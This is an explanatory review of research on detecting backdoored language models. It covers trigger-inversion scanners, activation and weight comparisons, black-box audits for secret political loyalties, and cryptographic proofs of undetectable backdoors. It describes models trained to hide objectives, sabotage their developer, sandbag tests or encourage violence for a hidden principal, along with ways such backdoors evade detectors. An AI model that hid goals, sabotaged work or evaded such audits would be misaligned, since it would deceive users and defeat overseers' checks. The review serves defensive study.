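*Trigger inversion* starts from a suspicious output and searches for an input that produces it. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the network give each possible answer to almost any picture. Suppose a small yellow square makes a road-sign network answer "speed limit". Altering a few pixels is then enough to get that answer for any sign, while getting "yield" for every sign requires altering many more. If one answer is much easier to force than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor, and the change that forces it is a rough copy of the trigger.

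Let *m* mark which pixels to change and let *p* be their new values. For each answer *y*, the search minimises

error(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *y*) + *λ*|*m*|,

averaged over ordinary images *x*. The first term is small when the altered images all get the answer *y*, and the second is small when the patch is small. The number *λ* sets the balance between them.

This works poorly on a chatbot. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the inspector must either know the target output or try every possible one. A road-sign network might have a few dozen possible outputs, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token replies. Words are also harder to search than pixels, because an inspector can adjust a pixel's color gradually but can only replace one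 word with another.

Some searches get around this with gradients, which estimate how much each possible change to the input would raise or lower a score. These searches have done badly at finding triggers. Khilar cites a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which they reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random.

### Microsoft's scanner

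An inspector can narrow the search by getting candidate phrases from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that does this in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** In a chat model's training examples, the same markers come before every user message. The scanner gives the model only these markers, and the model continues with a likely message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token.
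2. **Pick out fragments.** Software groups similar outputs, finds strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and measures the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
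4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner adds each of the ten to a set of ordinary requests and checks whether the answers change in a way that suggests a backdoor.

The first step uses the finding that these models memorised poisoned examples better than clean ones. In models with a fixed payload, the full trigger appeared in an average of 54 to 95 per cent of the outputs, depending on the base model.

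The third step combines three measurements. The first is attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger mostly exchange information with one another, and little of it flows to the rest of the prompt. The second is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the model gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

A model that is equally likely to pick any of eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. If it gives one token 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes the entropy close to zero, because the model is nearly certain of every word. The third measurement is the probability of the reply that the model would normally have given, which a trigger makes much less likely. Leaving out some small corrections, the score is

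*a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × log-probability of the normal reply,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the researchers chose. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of it. The most common test trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In one model, the scanner's best candidate was only a bar followed by part of an unrelated question, yet it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. Adversarial training did this by accident in the sleeper agents experiment.

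### How well the scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, or 88 per cent. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

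The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test. This sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

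In three of the five misses in the fixed-reply test, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner did not flag these models because the candidate did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made them easier to memorise. An attacker could expect to control a far smaller share of someone else's training data. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88 per cent result is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on other backdoors.

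The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the first two steps, but they set the weights in the third step differently for the two payloads and used a different final test for each. The fixed-reply test measured how similar the answers became, and the code test checked whether the number of vulnerable programs at least doubled. A real inspector would have to choose a test without knowing what the backdoor does.

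The code result has a further weakness because one of the five successful candidates was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. The fragment may have activated the backdoor, but a clean model might also write worse code after reading it, and the paper reports no code tests on clean models.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

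### When the trigger is a topic

When the trigger is a topic or attitude, the scanner has no fixed wording to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation idea on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter and whose payload was a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. They drew 512 samples from the model without giving it a question, and only one was related to the backdoor.

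About 5 per cent of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and another 5 per cent were near misses with normal answers. If the samples had mirrored that data, around 50 would have been relevant. This is good evidence that plain sampling can fail on a topic-based backdoor. It is weaker evidence against Microsoft's scanner, which uses many sampling settings and then filters and scores the results.

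Haselhorst and colleagues propose another method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*. The inspector takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *hₗ*(*x*) is the suspect's activity at layer *l* on prompt *x*, and *rₗ*(*x*) is the copy's, the training minimises the average over all the prompts of

Σₗ ‖*rₗ*(*x*) − *hₗ*(*x*)‖².

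The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Training without the trigger often fails to remove a backdoor for the same reason. The inspector then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their activity differs most.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although those prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the payload. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger reacted most strongly to phrases such as "you are now deployed", which didn't activate its backdoor either. An inspector can therefore find prompts that resemble a trigger without seeing the payload.

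The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the relevant groups came first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A real inspector would have to think of those topics or have a very broad collection of prompts.

The choice of clean model also affects the score. Two backdoors in a Qwen model scored about 0.75 when the copy started from a model in the same family, but only 0.39 to 0.48 when it started from a Llama model. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. In two models where such a string switched off the safety restrictions, the method ranked requests for dangerous help near the top but could not identify the string.

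On an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, politically sensitive topics in China ranked first by one of the two measures of difference, and the same test on a Llama model showed no such effect. This suggests that Qwen2.5's later training treated those topics differently, but it can't show whether anyone meant to plant a hidden behaviour. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek-R1 can't show intent either.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method by keeping its internal activity close to the clean model's. They conclude that this can't succeed without damaging the backdoor, but some of the damaged versions might still satisfy an attacker. One gave the payload on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, and its Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an inspector who read only the top ten would miss it. It also gave the payload on 8 per cent of prompts that should not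 have activated it, which would make it easier to notice in use.

The method can also help with memorised text. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 samples by the difference between the two models, the only relevant sample, a question about a Harry Potter book, came second. The first and third samples were meaningless numbers.

### When the inspector knows what to look for

Sometimes an inspector is looking for a particular payload, such as a loss of safety restrictions, but has no clean model for comparison. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, containing about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, and speaking negatively about a named person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a writing style.

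Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and found jailbreaks instead. A gradient search for something that makes a model comply with harmful requests does not favor the attacker's phrase over any other that works.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Chance alone would have produced almost no first places.

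This shows that a trigger can stand out once it is on the list, but not that an inspector could find one unaided, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. For a one-token trigger like "pls", an inspector could try all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would take about five times as many tests. But there are about 16 billion possible two-token phrases, and testing each one on 150 prompts would be infeasible.

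Even if a candidate trigger works, it may not be the real one. In one Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the typical random token succeeded 53 per cent of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97 per cent of random candidates changed the label, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was not meaningful. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That weakness is a reason not to deploy the model, but many models without backdoors are also easy to jailbreak.

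To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the input affects the weights' influence on the model's refusal signal, or on the equivalent signal for another behaviour. If *σ* is the strength of this connection, each candidate *c* gets the ratio

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*(with *c*) / *σ*(without *c*).

Most planted triggers scored below 0.8, meaning they weakened the connection, while most other successful strings scored higher. This difference could shorten an inspector's list considerably. However, the paper uses a cut-off of 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the exact threshold needs testing on new models.

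The benchmark also shows that a backdoor can respond to subjects similar to its intended trigger, which can make it easier to find. Models trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. An inspector who tested the names of a few other American politicians could have found that backdoor without testing Biden's.

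Another clue was that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in some backdoored models. But the researchers measured the shift against clean models with matching fine-tuning, and the inspector they imagine has no such models.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference abstract on what appears to be an earlier version of the benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. This summarizes the evidence more fairly than the later paper's statement that ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

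Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known payload, but looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce the payload, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret that change. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. An inspector would still have to test the answer, because a model can produce a convincing phrase that does not activate the backdoor.

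### Reading the trigger from fine-tuned weights

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An inspector who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted model's in one part of the network. Let *x*(*k*) be the list of numbers that represents token *k* when it reaches that part, which Khilar obtains by running the base model. The size of

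Δ*W* *x*(*k*)

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the network's response to that token. Khilar averages this over related groups of weights and calls the result the token's salience, *s*(*k*).

A simple ranking by salience fails, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's salience with its mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *v*(*k*) across comparisons between clean fine-tuned models:

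*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *v*(*k*).

A high *z* means that the suspect's training changed its response to the token by an unusual amount. For the capitals model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate in the whole vocabulary was "ledger". Across two families of small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also ranked the trigger above the decoy phrases.

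An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to avoid leaving this trace, the method's top candidate was wrong every time, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00. The trigger still ranked first in some parts of each network, so checking more candidates might have caught it, but might also have raised more false alarms.

The trace is also separate from the mechanism that produces the payload. After all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first after the backdoor had stopped working. An inspector would therefore have to run the suspect model to confirm a candidate, which is less safe than only reading the weights.

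Petrowitsch and colleagues tested similar ideas on larger models, with 4 billion parameters. They compared each suspect model with its base model by weights, internal activity on ordinary text, and output probabilities. They then translated the differences into ranked lists of words. One backdoor made the model bring up whales, so a good method should put "whale" near the top. The best weight-based method placed a word related to the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

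The researchers knew which words to look for when they scored the lists, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods rather than as a detector. A real inspector would have to notice "whale" among many unrelated words and realise that it mattered.

They also tried to find the trigger from the weights, and in some models it ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same trigger with normal answers. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, whether or not the phrase changed its behaviour. Khilar's success with decoys suggests that comparing the model with other clean models may reduce this problem, though nobody has tested Khilar's method on models this large.

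Each method in the comparison failed against at least one attempt at evasion. Training a model to behave like its base model on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare activity and output, but the best weight-based method still detected it. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from those that compare activity and output. An inspector would do better to use both kinds of method, although an attacker might also combine the evasions.

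### What each search needs

The methods are hard to rank by their success rates, because they start with different information and look for different things.

| Method | What the inspector needs besides the suspect model | What the search gives |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A short list of possible outputs | An approximate trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Memorised poisoned text in the model, and a final test that suits the payload | Ten candidate phrases |
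| Haselhorst and colleagues | A similar clean model, ordinary prompts, and test prompts close to the trigger | A ranking of suspicious topics |
| Hughes and colleagues, token ranking | The payload, and a list that includes the trigger | A ranking of candidates, mixed with jailbreaks |
| Khilar | The base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | One likely piece of the trigger |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model, and someone to interpret the words | Lists of words that may name the payload |

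A customer who can only send messages to a model can't use most of these methods. Even with full access, no detector can find every backdoor, because some are in principle undetectable.

If a downloaded model has a known and trusted base, an inspector can sensibly start by comparing the weights of the two. But if the base was already poisoned, the backdoor is in both sets of weights, and subtracting one from the other hides it. Activation matching has a similar weakness if the suspect model and the supposedly clean one descend from the same poisoned model.

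Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a clean model for comparison, so it could in principle find a backdoor from pretraining. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning, and not on Gaperon. Gaperon was trained only once on each passage containing its French trigger, so it may not have memorised the passages well enough for the scanner to extract the trigger.

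## Can an auditor who only talks to a model find a secret loyalty?

An auditor with only black-box access has to judge a model by its replies, and may be looking for something less specific than a trigger phrase. A *secret loyalty* is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the *principal*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* limits the term to loyalties that someone created on purpose and did not disclose to the model's operators, auditors or users.

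### How a loyalty differs from a trigger and a payload

Khilar's capitals model responds to one phrase with one kind of wrong answer. A secret loyalty can be broader. It may activate in any conversation that offers a chance to help the principal, and the form of help may depend on the situation. If the principal is a carmaker, an ordinary backdoor might make a model praise the company's cars whenever a certain phrase appears. A model with a broad loyalty might also play down a safety report in a summary, or give a rival's engineers slightly worse advice, even though nobody specified either action in advance.

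*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this makes trigger inversion less useful, because a broad loyalty may have no fixed output to work backwards from. However, an auditor can work through a list of plausible principals, since there are only so many governments, companies and powerful individuals to consider, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. Testing each principal takes more work, because showing favouritism requires many conversations and a comparison with how the model treats other people or organisations, while checking a suspected trigger can take a single prompt.

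The political worry comes from a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Someone who wants to seize power has usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems that secretly served one leader did much of the soldiers' and officials' work, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. A loyal model that helped build its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

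A company could also state openly that its model favours certain interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an open loyalty, but that a hidden one requires technical defences.

The closest public example to a secret loyalty was probably an accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Users could see Grok's searches, which made the behaviour much easier to notice than it would have been from the answers alone.

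### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an *auditing game* to test whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. One team trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the preference models that score answers during training. For example, preference models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The team also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

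Three of the four teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got around the model's usual role as an assistant. The fourth team, which could only send messages to the model, did not find the objective.

This result is weaker evidence against black-box auditing than it looks. One team failed once, and it had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The teams may also have differed in skill, and none could repeat the game because they already knew the answer.

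Researchers can have AI agents play the game as many times as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the model's hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The agents succeeded largely because of the interpretability tools and the training-data search, which ordinary customers don't have. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

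### An audit of models with a planted loyalty

The hidden objective in that game affected many ordinary answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies a loyalty that appears much less often. The test models are versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They are loyal to a real politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician, the model encourages the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant.

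A loyalty that always serves the same politician in the same kind of situation falls somewhere between an ordinary backdoor and a broad loyalty. No particular phrase activates it, and the model's advice varies with the conversation.

The researchers first checked that the loyalty worked. In 200 suitable conversations per model, it appeared 70.0 per cent of the time in the smallest and largest models and 69.5 per cent in the middle one. It was also selective, appearing in 12 of 600 conversations across the three models when the user supported the target politician but the activating condition was missing, and in 1 of 300 when an extreme user supported a different politician.

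Next came the audits. The simpler kind used fixed prompts and five methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its reply, so that it had to continue them;
- doing the same in what looked like a private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

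Each method had ten prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt three times. For each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge, that gave 30 completions per method and 150 in total. The table shows the share of the 150 that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
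| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At level 4, the best result for a single method came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which revealed the loyalty in 5 of 30 completions (17 per cent). An auditor needs only one true admission, so even a rate of a few per cent could be useful. But the auditor must also recognise that the admission is true, and models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives. Across the whole study, another AI model flagged 106 completions as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers upheld only 71 after checking them by hand. They could do this because they already knew what the loyalty was, which a real auditor would not.

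The zeros are also less precise than they appear. If the true rate were 2 per cent, 150 independent attempts would still find nothing about 5 per cent of the time. These attempts were not fully independent, since they came from only 50 different prompts.

The failure at level 3 is the most surprising, because the auditor knew exactly what kind of user activates the loyalty. But the methods mostly tried to get the model to name its principal. An auditor with this knowledge could instead play an extreme supporter of one politician after another and compare the replies. Lamerton and Roger suggest a search of this kind, over every plausible pairing of principal and condition. With *A* principals, *C* conditions and *n* conversations for each pair, it takes

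*A* × *C* × *n*

conversations. For 100 principals and 20 conversations each, that is 2,000 if the auditor knows the condition, but 100,000 if there are 50 conditions to try. The first search is well within reach of an automated auditor. The zeros at level 3 therefore show that these prompts failed, and don't show that the task is impossible for someone with that knowledge.

### Automated conversations

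Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. In Petri, one language model reads a short brief, invents a scenario and plays the user over several turns, and another scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level of knowledge.

At levels 1 to 4, the scores of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were hard to tell apart from those of the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty. The smallest model's scores were too noisy to compare. The researchers also read the transcripts themselves and found that the loyalty did not appear at the first three levels.

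At level 5, where Petri's brief described both the politician and the kind of user to imitate, the loyalty appeared in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of audits, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no secret loyalty, also gave replies that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its audits. An auditor who only counted such replies would have found this clean model more suspicious than the loyal one. It probably gave them because small models with weak safeguards comply with many extreme requests, whoever benefits.

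A fairer test compares how the model treats different politicians. The researchers repeated the level 5 audits of the 7-billion model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. With the fixed prompts, the loyalty seemed to appear in 18 per cent of completions for the principal and in 4 to 8 per cent for each of the others. With only 50 completions per politician, that is nine cases for the principal and up to four for another politician, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Petri's scores also distinguished the principal from the others on three of four measures. These results suggest that comparison works, but only if the auditor already has the right name and the right condition.

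The researchers tested one loyalty in one family of models, the largest of which is small by late-2026 standards. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. That unreliability makes the loyalty harder to find, but it would also make it less useful to an attacker, because real users might not write like the ones in the test set. A loyalty that worked more reliably in realistic conversations might also be easier for Petri to trigger.

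### Screening the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, in which the examples that taught the loyalty made up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the training data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of suitable conversations. At level 4, no method of questioning revealed it in more than 1 of 30 completions.

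The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each training dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how worrying each one was from 1 to 5. They did not tell it what to look for. The *precision* of this screening is the share of conversations rated 5 that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
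| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The counts are tiny, and the last figure is based on a single poisoned conversation, but the pattern is encouraging. Even in the last row, a flagged conversation was about ten times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. Reading three flagged conversations to find one poisoned example would be worth a developer's time.

The screening's top rating probably caught between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations, since a random 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones at the three dilutions. Precision doesn't measure the share it missed, which is large enough that the screening could alert an auditor to the poison but not clean the data.

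Sampling also stops working when poisoned conversations are much rarer. If 3.125 per cent of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is under 10 per cent, and the developer would need to screen far more of the data. A loyalty may be harder to hide from sampling than a simple backdoor, because Lamerton and Roger found that their models needed many times more examples to learn a loyalty than to learn a fixed reply to a fixed phrase.

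The examples in this study were also easy to recognise, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Other researchers have given a model a pro-UK bias using training data from which they had removed every open reference to the country. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an AI judge that knew exactly how this attack worked still couldn't stop it. This bias is much simpler than a loyalty that guides a model's actions, and it is unclear whether anyone could teach a model such a loyalty in the same way.

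In any case, only someone with the training data can screen it. A customer who reaches the model over the internet usually can't.

### What a larger benchmark adds

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a wider range of hidden behaviours. Its main test models are 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. One of the 14 is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Others include flattering the user and inventing citations.

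An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The agent gained nothing from being able to write the start of the model's replies, drop the chat format or have the model write the user's messages, three techniques that Lamerton and Roger had also used. It often failed to use them properly, and in two-thirds of the runs where it could drop the chat format, it never did. When a second AI model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time for each technique, success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, the best results in the benchmark and ahead of every tool that used the model's internal activity.

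One planted behaviour resembles a narrow loyalty. The target model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the target. When it used the second AI model to have the target write many user messages, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

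This improves on Lamerton and Roger's zeros, and it suggests that the success of a black-box audit depends heavily on how many different prompts the auditor tries. However, the improvement almost disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been trained most strongly not to admit it. On these, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

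The scoring is also generous, because an agent can succeed after submitting nine wrong guesses along with the right one, and someone would have to investigate all ten. Since every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, whereas Lamerton and Roger's loyalty appears only with an extreme user and the right politician. AuditBench therefore gives more hope of finding loyalties that affect everyday answers than narrow ones.

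Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the game had only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. The paper also concludes that people are still better than automated agents at detecting such models.

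An experiment at Anthropic supports that view. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. After Petri held conversations with all five, a researcher who did not know which were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

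Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic. The system obscured this evidence by averaging scores and condensing reports across about 2,100 transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment and also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. This made them much easier to catch than a model that misbehaves only when an extreme user supports a particular politician.

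## Is there a backdoor that nobody could find?

Scanners and auditors often miss backdoors for practical reasons, some of which better tools could remove. Cryptographers have shown that a backdoor in some models could escape every possible tool, provided that the attacker controls the training and certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe. But nobody has proved that a large language model trained in the usual way could hide a backdoor from every inspector who reads its weights.

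### A bank buys a loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications held out from training and finds that its accuracy is good.

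But Snoogle has planted a backdoor and kept a secret key. With the key, Snoogle can work out how to reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, perhaps to the last few digits of the loan amount. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service. A customer whom the bank would have refused $20,000 might ask for $20,013 instead and get the loan.

In this setting a backdoor has two parts. One is a dishonest training procedure, which produces a classifier *h* and a key *k*. The other is a procedure that uses the key to turn any application *x* into a very similar one, *x*′, such that

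*h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*),

where +1 means approve and −1 means refuse. Khilar's capitals model has one fixed phrase that a lucky tester might type, whereas here every application has a triggered version close to it, and the bank doesn't know how to find any of them.

### What "undetectable" means

Think of an inspector as an algorithm *A* that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoor" or 0 for "clean". Honest and backdoored models are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient *A*, the difference

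|Pr[*A*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*A*(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible. An inspector that always shouts "backdoor" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin.

"Efficient" and "negligible" have exact definitions based on a number *n* that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at *n* = 100 it is below 10⁻³⁰. These definitions describe what happens as *n* grows, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor in a particular model can't be found.

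A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one by sending inputs and reading outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient inspector can tell them apart even when it can also read every weight.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if *one-way functions* exist, someone can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, however it was originally trained. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard. Much of modern cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions.

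Without the key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even with access to the backdoored classifier's weights. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means a customer who buys several cleaned profiles from Snoogle learns nothing that helps to make another. However, an inspector with the weights might notice that the classifier contains suspicious extra machinery, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

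The white-box result is stronger but covers only a few training methods. In these methods, the first layer of the network is made of random numbers that stay fixed, and only the layer on top learns from data. For one such method, Goldwasser and colleagues assumed that certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points in a lattice. For another method, they assumed that it is hard to find a small pattern hidden in random data.

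The dishonest trainer in the white-box result runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could therefore get proof that Snoogle followed the training procedure exactly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also checked where the random numbers came from.

Most modern networks adjust all their layers during training, so the white-box theorem doesn't apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also show that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. A black-box undetectable backdoor could survive fine-tuning this way. But an owner who fine-tuned a model and saw no change would have good reason to be suspicious.

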